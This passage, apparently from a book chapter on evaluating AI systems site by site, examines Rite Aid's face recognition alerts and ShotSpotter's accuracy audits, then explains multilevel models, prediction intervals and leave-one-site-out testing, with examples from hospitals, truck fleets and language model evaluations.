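These bounds differ by the share of true cases that are missing. For the sepsis model, the bounds are 54% and 64% at Emory but 42% and 72% at Michigan. All four sites' ranges overlap, so determining from the reported figures which site's alerts caught the largest share of sepsis cases requires an assumption about the excluded patients.

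Often nobody knows how many of the missing cases had the condition. If the condition was as common among them as among the other cases, the bounds for the eye-screening trial are 84% and 88%, so the missing images hardly matter. For the Moscow system the bounds are 49% and 91%, a range too wide to be much use. Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink when the site collects more cases with the same share missing.

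The uncertainty shrinks when someone finds out what happened to the missing patients. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, a study of a conventional screening programme, followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it and 28.4% again had ungradable images. If their eyes had not changed in the meantime, between 10% and 38% had retinopathy at the first screening, whereas without the follow-up the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

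Following everyone is expensive, so an operator can check a random sample instead. In Moscow, a committee of doctors inspected 20 random results a week and judged 83 of 100 acceptable. But the committee sampled only X-rays that had results, so it could not assess X-rays that never got a result. A better sample would come from the list of everything a site tried to send.

Random sampling also helps with verification bias if the reviewers assess cases whether or not the system flagged them. Brant and colleagues did this in India, drawing a random sample of images roughly once a quarter for specialists to grade. The sample still left out images on which the graders could not agree. It was also far too small to assess individual sites, with 146 severe cases across 45 sites, or about three per site on average.

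## Failures at particular stores, branches and plants

Hospitals usually learn later which of their patients had sepsis, but shops and police forces that act on an AI system's alerts often never learn whether an alert was right. A site where the system performs badly can therefore go unnoticed for longer. Local figures are available for two such systems: the face recognition that the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used in its stores, and ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts more than 170 police departments.

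### Rite Aid's shared watchlist

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. Store staff uploaded pictures of suspects to a watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist pictures. When the similarity score passed a threshold, staff got an alert on their phones. For most watchlist pictures, the alert included an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

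The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleges in its complaint (FTC, 2023) that Rite Aid did not test the accuracy of its facial recognition system before installing it, during the pilot or afterwards. The company therefore had no error rate for the chain or for any individual store. The FTC also alleges that Rite Aid sought a large watchlist and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

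The complaint does show where some of the alerts occurred. On 16 May 2020, employees at a store in the Bronx, New York, uploaded a picture that caused more than 1,000 alerts by July. Over 99% of them were in or near Los Angeles. Two other pictures had a similar history.

| Picture uploaded in or near | Alerts | Where the alerts occurred | What staff recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx | over 1,000 | over 99% around Los Angeles | outcomes for under 3% of alerts, all bad matches |
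| Seattle | hundreds | under 10% around Seattle, over half around New York, a quarter around Los Angeles | over three quarters of recorded outcomes were bad matches |
| Norfolk, Virginia | hundreds | mostly around Detroit, New York and Philadelphia | over 100 bad matches |

The Bronx picture accounted for nearly 5% of the chain's alerts in that period, so the total must have been slightly more than 20,000. With tens of thousands of people on the watchlist, the average was about one alert per person or fewer, which would have looked harmless. Deleting the Bronx picture would have reduced the chain's total by only nearly 5%. The store that uploaded the picture would also have had trouble noticing the problem, because only about ten of the picture's alerts occurred outside the Los Angeles area.

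The FTC chose these examples to support its case, so they don't show the results for a typical picture. Its broader counts show that from December 2019 to July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had uploaded the picture. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant store's alert for the same person that one person could hardly have caused both.

Sharing one watchlist among all stores explains much of this. The expected number of false alerts at a store is

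visitors × pictures on the list × chance of a false match in one comparison.

Suppose a store has 1,000 visitors a day, the list has 20,000 pictures and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10 million. The store gets two false alerts a day, although the software is right in 99.99999% of comparisons with people who are not on the list. If the store compared visitors with only the 500 pictures from its own area, it would get one false alert every 20 days and lose few correct alerts, because most people shop near home. The prevalence of Bronx shoplifters among Los Angeles customers is close to zero, so alerts for them in Los Angeles have a very low positive predictive value, meaning that nearly all are false.

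The chance of a false match also depends on the picture. Many of Rite Aid's pictures were blurred, badly lit or taken from the side, against the company's own rules. According to the FTC, one picture caused over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores within five days. A store's results therefore depend partly on how carefully staff at other stores take photographs.

### Stores in different neighbourhoods

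About 80% of Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system (the ratio of installation share to store share was 0.60/0.20 = 3 there and 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 elsewhere). Rite Aid had given priority to what it called urban areas and to stores along public transport routes.

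Alerts also seem to have been less reliable in some of these stores. In its press release, the FTC says that false positives were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. The evidence in the complaint is less direct. There, the FTC says that alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores, and that alerts with low scores were more often wrong. The complaint doesn't give the size of the difference or separate the software's accuracy on different faces from other possible causes, such as worse lighting in some stores. The FTC notes that many face recognition products produce more false matches for Black and Asian people.

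Rite Aid could have made this comparison using only the scores and the stores' addresses. The alerts on employees' phones generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell from them whether their store's matches were mostly weak or mostly strong.

### Alerts without outcomes

Rite Aid's first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. Its second system did, and company policy required staff to record an outcome for every alert, but they left about two thirds of alerts without one between December 2019 and July 2020. The recorded outcomes could therefore narrow the true error rate only to a range about 67 percentage points wide.

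The Bronx picture, the worst one, also had the fewest records. If staff recorded outcomes for a third of the 20,000 or so alerts between mid-May and July, they recorded about 7,000. Only about 30 of those, less than half a percent, were for the Bronx picture, although it caused nearly 5% of the alerts. An error rate based on recorded outcomes would therefore have given it a tenth of its proper weight.

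Even the recorded outcomes were only the impressions of staff with no training in comparing faces. Over half the entries on the watchlist had no name, so staff often couldn't check a customer's identity. They recorded thousands of cases in which they had asked a customer to leave because of a match with a nameless picture. In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

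Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Rite Aid "covert surveillance program" falsely ID'd customers as shoplifters, FTC says*, the company said that the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot before the FTC's investigation began. The FTC says the system was used in hundreds of stores. Both descriptions could be fair. According to the complaint, a single picture triggered alerts at about 130 stores, which were a majority of those with the system, so the total was roughly 130 to 260.

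The company settled the case, so no court examined the evidence. It accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. If it uses a similar system later, it must test the system first, monitor it, and shut it down if inaccurate results put customers at risk. The published evidence shows that some stores received large numbers of false alerts because of pictures from elsewhere, but it is not enough to rank the stores or to calculate what share of all alerts was false.

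### ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system made by SoundThinking, has an overall accuracy figure. Its sensors pick up loud bangs across a neighbourhood, and software estimates where each one came from and filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. SoundThinking employees then listen to the remaining recordings and decide whether to alert the police, usually within a minute.

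SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter, its gunshot detection system, is 97% accurate. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (Edgeworth Economics, 2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, confirmed a figure of 97.63% for 2022, when customers received 270,367 alerts. The audit counts four kinds of error: false alarms, gunshots that the system or its reviewers mistook for something else, gunshots the system missed, and gunshots it placed more than 25 metres from their true position. An error counts only if the customer reports it and SoundThinking confirms it in its own review. If officers find nothing and don't tell the company, the alert counts as correct.

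Customers rarely report false alarms. In 2022 they did so for 0.36% of alerts, or about 970 in all. New York's police department classified 47 alerts as unfounded in June 2023, for reasons such as firecrackers. That was 5% of the city's alerts for the month, about 14 times the audit's 0.36%. At 47 a month, New York's unfounded alerts would equal more than half of the false alarms that customers worldwide reported in 2022.

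An earlier audit, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), tested whether underreporting by some customers affected its accuracy figures. It first removed the 10% of customers who reported possible errors least often. Accuracy fell from 97.79% to 97.26% for 2021, and by 0.7 points for each of the two previous years. It then assumed that these customers had reported as many errors as the customer at the tenth percentile, and accuracy again fell by less than a point. This second test is weak, because the customer at the tenth percentile still reports fewer errors than about 90% of customers. Neither test could detect a kind of error that hardly any customer reports.

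Edgeworth also found that no single customer could significantly change the overall rate, so a serious failure in one city would barely affect it. Manhattan, for example, had only about 0.6% of worldwide alerts in 2022. Neither audit gives the accuracy for individual customers.

### Five boroughs of New York

Borough-level results are available for New York because its contract requires ShotSpotter to detect and locate at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in each borough. Other cities usually assess the whole coverage area together. If a borough falls short in two months of the same quarter, the company owes the city two weeks' fees for that borough. SoundThinking (2024) reported the monthly results for January 2022 to June 2024 in a letter to the city. The table covers the 27 months from April 2022, when the current terms took effect.

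| Borough | Share of coverage area | Months below 90% | Lowest month | Quarters with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 42% | 1 | 86% | 0 |
| Queens | 22% | 1 | 85% | 0 |
| Bronx | 20% | 4 | 86% | 0 |
| Manhattan | 8% | 9 | 83% | 3 |
| Staten Island | 8% | 3 | 81% | 1 |

Only 27 of the 150 monthly borough results in SoundThinking's letter are 97% or higher, although the company writes that its performance in New York is consistent with the accuracy of more than 97% across all customers. New York may be a difficult place to detect gunfire. The city's police may also report missed shots more carefully than other customers do, because the contract attaches a penalty to them. If so, the worldwide figure is too high because other customers report too few misses.

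Manhattan had the most persistent trouble. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, ShotSpotter failed to reach 90% there in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The worst result in 2022 was 78%, in February. The company blamed street noise, the density of buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and moved and replaced sensors. Manhattan's monthly results averaged 94% in 2023 but only 90% in the first half of 2024, with a low of 83% in May.

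A citywide figure would have hidden this. In February 2022 the other four boroughs had results between 90% and 96%, and the city's average, weighted by coverage area, was 92.6%, above the 90% target. Manhattan could have dropped to 46% that month without pulling the city's average below 90%. Area is only a stand-in for the proper weight, each borough's share of the gunfire, but doubling Manhattan's weight would still have given an average of 91%.

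By the same calculation, the city fell below 90% after April 2022 only in July 2022, when every borough except the Bronx missed the target. One month is not enough for a penalty, so SoundThinking would have owed nothing under a citywide rule. Under the borough rule, it paid $90,756.

Under the borough rule, 10 of the 18 results below 90% in the table still led to no penalty because the same borough had no second low month in the quarter. Some leniency is reasonable because monthly results vary by chance. Manhattan had about 144 known shootings a month in 2022, so if ShotSpotter's true detection rate were exactly 90%, chance would typically move the monthly result by about 2.5 points. Chance could therefore explain a result of 88% in one month, but it is much harder to attribute the 83% result to chance, and that month also led to no penalty.

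A borough's overall result can hide poor performance in one neighbourhood, just as a hospital's can hide a faulty scanner. The police could not easily investigate such a failure because the company does not tell them exactly where its sensors are.

### False alarms that improve the score

The contract measures performance as

alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds).

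This resembles sensitivity, but the numerator includes every alert, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so false alarms raise the score. In February 2022 Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 undetected shootings, which gives 105/135, or 78%. If ShotSpotter had sent another 165 alerts, all of them false, the score would have been 270/300, or 90%, even though the system had detected no more shootings. Nothing in the audit suggests that the company did this, but a buyer who relies on the formula cannot tell a sensitive system from one that sends too many false alerts.

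The other terms depend on somebody noticing what the system missed. SoundThinking learns of a missed shooting only when the police hear about it another way, such as through a 911 call, and tell the company. The company itself cites an estimate that residents don't report 75% to 80% of the city's gunfire. This is the verification bias described earlier, since nearly every detected shot enters the formula and most undetected ones may not.

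In Manhattan in 2022, ShotSpotter had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, for an official detection rate of 87.7%. If residents and patrols report only 20% to 25% of the shots that the system misses, it actually missed between 852 and 1,065 and detected between 59% and 64% of the gunfire. That assumes every alert was correct, so the real share would be lower if some were not. But people may report serious shootings more often. In June 2023, somebody had called 911 about 73% of the shootings that police confirmed after an alert. If people reported the same share of misses, the detection rate would be 84%. This estimate is probably too high, because 911 calls are one of the ways police confirm that an alert was a shooting.

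Another approach is to count only confirmed shootings, whether detected or missed. The contract requires police confirmation for missed shootings but not for alerts. In the two months of 2022 that the auditors sampled, police confirmed 17% and 20% of alerts across the city. If those rates held for Manhattan's alerts all year, the system detected between 258 and 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 55% to 59%. This estimate is rough because Manhattan's confirmation rate could easily have differed from the city's.

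### What police found at the scene

The New York auditors were more concerned about false alarms. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classified 47 as unfounded (5%), and found too little evidence to decide about the other 771 (82%). They spent at least 427 hours investigating the alerts they could not confirm. In the other months of early 2023, they confirmed between 8% and 13% of alerts as shootings.

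SoundThinking objects that the audit measures the wrong thing. It says that gunmen flee, witnesses refuse to talk, revolvers leave no shell casings on the ground, and most alerts come at night, when officers have little access to private cameras. The company published recordings of five alerts that police never confirmed and says that anyone can hear gunfire in them. The recordings support its claim that unconfirmed alerts can be real, but the company chose the five, so they don't show how many of the 771 were. The police department also rejects confirmed shootings as a measure and says that later investigations may confirm more, but it does not track how often that happens.

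The June figures could support either side. The positive predictive value was anywhere from 13%, if all 771 undecided alerts were false, to 95%, if they were all gunfire. Reviewers could narrow that range by listening to a random sample of the undecided recordings without knowing what the company had decided.

The police department also defends the system on the grounds that it brings officers to the scene faster. In public data, the average response took four minutes for alerts and almost nine for 911 calls. But the 911 figure covered all critical incidents, including burglaries and robberies. When the auditors compared only outdoor gunfire, for June 2023, responses to alerts were 1 minute and 38 seconds faster. The department argues that the true difference is larger because people often hesitate before they call.

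Chicago, ShotSpotter's largest customer in 2018, had a similar dispute. *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded a probable gun crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The share would be 26% if every alert without an outcome had led to a gun crime report, but that is unlikely. The data included 8,379 events that the city's dispatchers had marked as duplicates, which is close to the 8,346 alerts without an outcome. If these are largely the same events, 10.9% is the better figure.

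SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that the inspectors examined how the police used ShotSpotter rather than how well it works, and that they had incomplete data. The first point is fair, because a crime report depends on what officers do after they arrive, much as the sepsis model's results depended on what doctors ordered.

Pittsburgh's auditors reached a more favourable result than New York's by counting differently. The City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) classes 63% of alerts from 2018 to 2023 as productive, but this includes the 45% of all alerts after which officers decided that no report was necessary. Officers wrote a report after 16% of alerts and made an arrest after less than 1%. Without the alerts that needed no report, Pittsburgh's productive share would be about 17%, within the range that the New York auditors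 found.

| Place and period | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, 2022 | The customer reported no error that the company accepted | 97.6% |
| Manhattan, 2022 | The alert went out, compared with known misses | 87.7% |
| Pittsburgh, 2018 to 2023 | Officers wrote a report, took action or needed no report | 63% |
| New York, June 2023 | Officers confirmed a shooting | 13% |
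| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | Officers recorded a probable gun crime | 9.1% |

This table does not establish that ShotSpotter works better in Pittsburgh than in Chicago. Even categories with the same name can cover different things in different cities. Police in Pittsburgh classified 25% of alerts as unfounded, compared with 5% in New York, but New York has a separate category for alerts that officers could neither confirm nor rule out. Some of Pittsburgh's unfounded alerts would probably have been put in that category in New York.

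A comparison within one city is more informative, because the same officers use the same categories. In Pittsburgh, 61% of 911 calls about gunfire were productive and 24% were unfounded, almost the same as for ShotSpotter. Many people would consider 911 calls a reasonable standard for an automatic system. The Pittsburgh result doesn't contradict the low figures from New York and Chicago, since police may find just as little after a 911 call. However, 911 calls come from the whole city, while ShotSpotter covers just over a third of it, so the two groups may include different kinds of incident.

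Differences within cities matter because alerts are unevenly spread. Two of Chicago's police districts received 23.7% of all alerts. The inspectors found evidence that some officers had started to treat people differently in places with frequent alerts, for example by citing the number of alerts in an area as a reason for stopping someone. If many alerts in such a district are false, its residents bear most of the harm, and a citywide rate would not show this.

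The Chicago Office of Inspector General gives one result by district: how often police recovered a gun when they stopped someone after an alert. The rate was 17.2% in the 11th District and 4.7% in the 9th. Chance could account for part of that gap, because only 1,056 alerts had a matching record of a stop, an average of 88 for each of the 12 districts with sensors. The rate also depends on whom the officers chose to stop.

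The New York City Comptroller recommended that the police publish the number of ShotSpotter alerts, the share officers confirm and the number of shootings the system misses. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and warned that people who don't know the data could misinterpret them. The audit gives a separate count of missed shootings for Manhattan but reports confirmed alerts only for the city as a whole. Readers therefore can't tell whether Manhattan, where ShotSpotter missed the largest share of known shootings, also had more than its share of false alarms, or whether the system issued alerts less readily there.

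## Estimating differences between sites with multilevel models

Even when an operator publishes results for every site, many of those results rest on few cases. Suppose 20 hospitals use a system whose true sensitivity is 80% at every one, and each hospital has 50 true cases a year. Chance alone typically moves a hospital's measured sensitivity by 5.7 points, so the best and worst hospitals will probably differ by about 20 points. An operator who trusts the 20 separate figures will see failures that don't exist, but one who uses a single figure for all 20 will miss a hospital where the system really has failed.

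Developers face the same dilemma when they build a model. In *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population*, Yordanov, Ravelli and colleagues (2024) predicted which patients would die within 30 days of receiving a new heart valve through a catheter, using data on 16,661 patients from all 16 Dutch hospitals that perform the procedure. One model for all hospitals had an average AUROC of 0.68. Separate models for each hospital averaged 0.65, and two hospitals had too few deaths to fit a model at all. Of the other 14 hospitals, 13 got a poorly calibrated model. But the shared model was also poorly calibrated at 7 of the 16 hospitals when tested on hospitals left out of its training.

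A *multilevel model*, also called a hierarchical model, is a compromise between pooling all sites and estimating each site separately. It treats cases as nested in sites and jointly estimates the average, the spread between sites and each site's value.

### The two-level model

The simplest version has one equation for the cases within a site and another for the sites:

y(s) = θ(s) + e(s), where e(s) ~ Normal(0, v(s))

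θ(s) = μ + u(s), where u(s) ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here y(s) is the measured result at site *s*, and θ(s) is its true result, which an operator would find with unlimited cases. The chance error e(s) has a variance v(s) that shrinks as the site collects more cases. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, v(s) is p(1 − p)/n. In the second equation, μ is the average over sites and u(s) is the site's difference from that average. The *between-site variance* τ² measures how much true results vary between sites. If its square root τ is 5 points, about two thirds of sites are within 5 points of the average and about 95% are within 10.

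Both simpler approaches are special cases of a multilevel model. If τ is zero, every site has the same true result and one estimate is enough. If τ is extremely large, the other sites contain no information about any given site, so each site needs a separate estimate. A multilevel model estimates τ from the data.

A multilevel model can separate real differences between sites from chance because chance adds a known amount to the variance. Suppose many hospitals have 50 true cases each and an average sensitivity of 80%, and their measured sensitivities have a variance of 57 (a standard deviation of 7.5 points). Chance accounts for 80 × 20 / 50 = 32 of this variance. The remaining 25 is the between-site variance, so the between-site standard deviation, τ, is 5 points. Statistical software estimates all these quantities at once, but it relies on the same subtraction.

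For yes-or-no results such as sensitivity, analysts usually prefer the logistic form:

flagged cases at site *s* ~ Binomial(n(s), p(s))

ln[p(s) / (1 − p(s))] = μ + u(s), where u(s) ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The left side of the second line is the *log-odds*, which can take any value while p(s) stays between 0 and 100%. The simpler version has no such limit, so with an average of 95% and a τ of 5 points, it would put about one site in six above 100%. The two versions differ little near 80%. A sensitivity of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and 5 points correspond to about 0.31. The middle 95% of sites then runs from 68% to 88% in the log-odds version, compared with 70% to 90% in the simpler one.

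### Partial pooling

The estimate for each site is a weighted average of its own result and the overall average:

estimate for site *s* = w(s) × y(s) + (1 − w(s)) × μ

w(s) = τ² / (τ² + v(s))

The weight w(s) is close to 1 for a site with many cases and close to 0 for a site with few. Statisticians call this *partial pooling* and the resulting pull towards the average *shrinkage*.

Suppose the average sensitivity is 80%, τ is 5 points and one site's measured sensitivity is 60%. The table shows how the model's estimate for that site depends on the number of true cases used to measure the 60%.

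| True cases | Chance variance | Weight on the site's own result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 0.07 | 79% | 69% to 88% |
| 50 | 32 | 0.44 | 71% | 64% to 79% |
| 500 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 62% | 59% to 66% |

With 50 cases, for example, the weight is 25 / (25 + 32) = 0.44, and the estimate is 0.44 × 60 + 0.56 × 80 = 71%. The calculation uses the average sensitivity of 80% to compute the chance variance. Using the site's own 60% instead would raise the estimate to 73% for 50 cases and 63% for 500. The logistic form gives almost the same results as the table.

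If τ really is 5 points, 71% is a reasonable estimate for a site that found only 60% of its cases. In that case, very few sites have a true sensitivity near 60%, and many more have a true sensitivity of 70% or 75% but scored low by chance. Sites that score 60% on 50 cases have an average true sensitivity of 71%, and their results next year will also average 71%. Across the whole portfolio, shrinkage lowers the average squared error from 32 to 14.

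However, the adjusted estimates are a poor guide to how much sites differ. With 50 cases per site, the measured results have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the true results 5 points and the adjusted estimates only 3.3 points. A chart of the measured results therefore exaggerates the differences between sites, while a chart of the adjusted estimates understates them. τ is a better guide to the spread.

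### The range to expect at a new site

A hospital that is thinking of buying the system needs a *prediction interval*, which describes where a new, comparable site might lie, and not just the 95% confidence interval for the average. Yin and Du (2026), in *Modified frailty index versus risk analysis index for 30-day mortality*, give the formulas for both:

confidence interval = μ ± t × SE

prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

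SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of sites, about 2.1 for 20 sites and 3.2 for four. With 20 hospitals of 50 true cases each, an average of 80% and a τ of 5 points, the standard error is √(57/20) = 1.7 points. The confidence interval runs from 76% to 84% and the prediction interval from 69% to 91%. With 2,000 such hospitals, the confidence interval would narrow to less than half a point on either side, but the prediction interval would still be about 70% to 90% because the hospitals would still differ from one another as much as before.

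The confidence interval is also too narrow if an analyst ignores the sites. If the 20 hospitals had 500 true cases each, treating all 10,000 cases as independent would give a standard error of 0.4 points. The correct figure is 1.2 points, because 20 hospitals are a small sample of hospitals however many patients they have. Reinke and colleagues found the same problem in surgical AI, where ignoring how frames are grouped in videos can understate the uncertainty.

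Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, combined 34 studies of models that predict sepsis. The average AUROC was 0.913, with a confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983. They calculated these on the log-odds scale, where the average is 2.35, the between-study variance 0.665 and the standard error about 0.14. The prediction interval is therefore

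2.35 ± 2.03 × √(0.665 + 0.14²) = 0.67 to 4.03,

which converts back to 0.66 and 0.98. By the same calculation, about one new setting in eight would have an AUROC below 0.80, although the confidence interval comes nowhere near that value.

This prediction interval is of limited use to a buyer because the 34 studies tested different models. It reflects differences between products as well as between hospitals, and differences in how researchers defined sepsis and how far ahead they predicted it. When a study tested several models, Lee and colleagues used its main model or its best clinically relevant one, which probably makes the average too high. Some studies also used the same public patient records, but keeping only one study for each shared source left 22 studies and hardly changed the interval (0.683 to 0.985).

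A buyer would learn more from a prediction interval for one product. The formulas give an average AUROC of 0.65 for the nine hospitals that used version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.71 and a prediction interval from 0.49 to 0.82. The prediction interval means that the model could have performed anywhere from no better than chance to fairly well at a tenth hospital.

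### What I² measures

The approximate formula for *I²*, the share of variation that chance does not explain, shows why it is a poor guide to the size of the differences between sites:

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical chance variance).

If all sites are the same size, I² equals the weight in partial pooling. It depends on the number of cases at each site as well as on the differences between sites. With τ fixed at 5 points, I² is 44% if each site has 50 true cases, 89% if each has 500 and 99% if each has 5,000.

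Yin and Du's review contains a good example, although it concerns simple frailty scores, not AI. The scores predict which patients will die within 30 days of surgery.

| Score | Patient groups | Average AUROC | I² | τ (log-odds scale) | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Frailty Index | 39 | 0.634 | 98.8% | 0.17 | 0.551 to 0.709 |
| Risk Analysis Index | 30 | 0.767 | 99.8% | 0.42 | 0.579 to 0.888 |
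| Clinical Frailty Scale | 6 | 0.757 | 77.4% | 0.50 | 0.421 to 0.930 |

The first two scores have almost the same I², but the second has a prediction interval about twice as wide. The Clinical Frailty Scale has the lowest I² but the widest interval, partly because only six groups of patients contributed to it. I² can fall when the estimated spread rises. When Yin and Du removed overlapping groups of patients from the analysis of the Modified Frailty Index, I² fell from 98.8% to 89.6%, while τ rose slightly from 0.17 to 0.18.

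For this reason Lee and colleagues, who found an I² of 99.98% for the sepsis models, also calculated prediction intervals.

### Leaving out one site at a time

A developer with data from several sites can also test directly how a model performs at a new site. In *leave-one-site-out testing*, the developer trains the model on all sites but one, tests it on the remaining site, and repeats this until every site has been left out once. This gives one performance figure per site, each from a model trained without that site's data.

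Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, did this with 328 haemodialysis patients at four centres in Guangdong, China. Their model estimates whether patients take their medicines differently from what doctors prescribed. It uses each patient's income, whether they live in a town, and their answers to a questionnaire about beliefs about medicines. The model had an AUROC of 0.723 on the patients used to build it, which fell only to 0.701 after a standard correction for testing a model on its own training data.

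| Centre left out | Patients | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 0.628 | 0.23 |
| B | 100 | 0.789 | 1.28 |
| C | 70 | 0.462 | 0.06 |
| D | 77 | 0.773 | 1.99 |

The standard correction missed most of the problem because it resamples patients from the same four centres. It estimates how the model might perform on new patients at those centres, not at a fifth. At centre C, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Its calibration slope there was near zero instead of the ideal 1, meaning that patients with high and low predicted risks had similar outcomes. At centre D, the model ranked patients well but predicted risks that were far too high. According to the study's calibration figures, a predicted risk of 78% there corresponded to an actual rate of about 40%.

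The centres are too small for precise AUROC estimates. If each had the study's overall mix of outcomes, chance could shift its AUROC by 0.12 to 0.14 in either direction. That is not enough to explain a range from 0.46 to 0.79, so the centres probably differ. But four centres are far too few to estimate how much they differ, and a prediction interval from these results would cover almost every possible AUROC. The AUROCs may also be too high, because Lin and colleagues chose the three predictors after looking at the data from all four centres.

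Merging the predictions for all 328 patients gave an AUROC of 0.601, which is lower than the average across the four sites, whether weighted by site (0.66) or by case (0.68). The merged figure is probably lower because it also compares patients whose scores came from different versions of the model.

Yordanov and colleagues had far more data, and their results show how an average over left-out sites can mislead. They measured calibration with an intercept (ideally 0) and a slope (ideally 1). Across the 16 hospitals, the shared model had an average intercept of −0.01 and an average slope of 0.88, with a confidence interval for the slope that included 1. Although these averages look good, the intercept or the slope differed significantly from its ideal value at seven hospitals. Chance alone would produce one or two such hospitals. Predictions that were too high at some hospitals probably offset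 predictions that were too low at others. Some of the other nine hospitals may also have been miscalibrated, because with an average of 35 deaths per hospital the test could easily miss a moderate error.

Leave-one-site-out testing trains a slightly different model for each test, so it evaluates the method of building a model rather than the final model. It also covers only sites that shared their data, and these may differ from sites that did not.

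### Fleets of trucks

Engineers use multilevel models for groups of machines in which some have long records and others almost none. Bull, Di Francesco and colleagues predicted how often alternators fail in trucks maintained by the manufacturer Scania (*Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling for Knowledge Transfer Across Engineering Fleets via Multitask Learning*, 2022). Scania's engineers helped divide the trucks into eight sub-fleets. The largest had 180 observations of the failure rate at different times in service, and the smallest had one.

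Bull and colleagues model the logarithm of the failure rate as a straight line over time plus a curve. Each sub-fleet has its own line, and the intercepts and slopes of these lines come from shared distributions. The curve, which matters most early in a truck's life, is the same for all sub-fleets. They compared this multilevel model with separate models for each sub-fleet and with a single model for all trucks. To do this, they held back a quarter of the data and calculated its log-likelihood under each model, which is higher when the model made the held-back observations more probable.

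| Sub-fleet | Observations | One model for all | Separate models | Multilevel model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | −24.1 | 150.2 | 166.2 |
| 2 | 108 | 0.8 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 70 | −4.5 | 57.7 | 64.8 |
| 4 | 49 | −4.0 | 47.0 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 15 | −2.4 | 8.5 | 25.7 |
| 6 | 7 | −2.8 | −3.2 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 7 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −13.6 |
| Total | | −43.5 | 355.5 | 409.6 |

The single model did worst overall, and the multilevel model beat the separate models in six of the seven sub-fleets that Bull and colleagues could test. The uncertainty about the lines also fell, with standard deviations on average 90% smaller for the slopes and 73% smaller for the intercepts. The largest reductions were in the sub-fleets with few observations. Partial pooling explains only part of the improvement, because the separate models also had to estimate their own curves. That may be why even sub-fleet 1, which had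 plenty of data, benefited.

In sub-fleet 7, the multilevel model did worse than both alternatives. Bull and colleagues suspect that the label is unreliable and that the sub-fleet contains more than one kind of truck. The sub-fleet had only seven observations, and each test used about two of them, so the result could also be due to chance. Still, it warns anyone who groups sites that information from other groups can make the predictions for one group worse, a problem engineers call *negative transfer*.

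The study's other example is a wind farm, where the model predicts each turbine's output from the wind speed. Operators deliberately limit some turbines much more often than others, so most turbines have little data on limited operation, and sharing that data across the farm makes it more useful. *Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) mentions similar work on helicopter blades and wind turbine foundations, where sharing information also reduced uncertainty for structures with little data.

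### Tests of language models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses the same approach to evaluate language models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes the institute's method and software. Test questions take the place of cases, and subject areas replace sites. The statistical model can have further levels, such as benchmarks within a subject area.

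In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It got 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. The pooled accuracy is 78% because most of the questions were about reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance is halfway between the accuracies for the two areas. Luettgau and colleagues call the pooled figure an overestimate, but the two figures measure different things, just as case-weighted and site-weighted averages do.

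They also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval, which would be wider anyway. A conventional 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the multilevel model's 44% to 49%. With more than a thousand questions in each area, partial pooling has almost no effect. It helps much more when data are scarce, as in tests of AI agents in which a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

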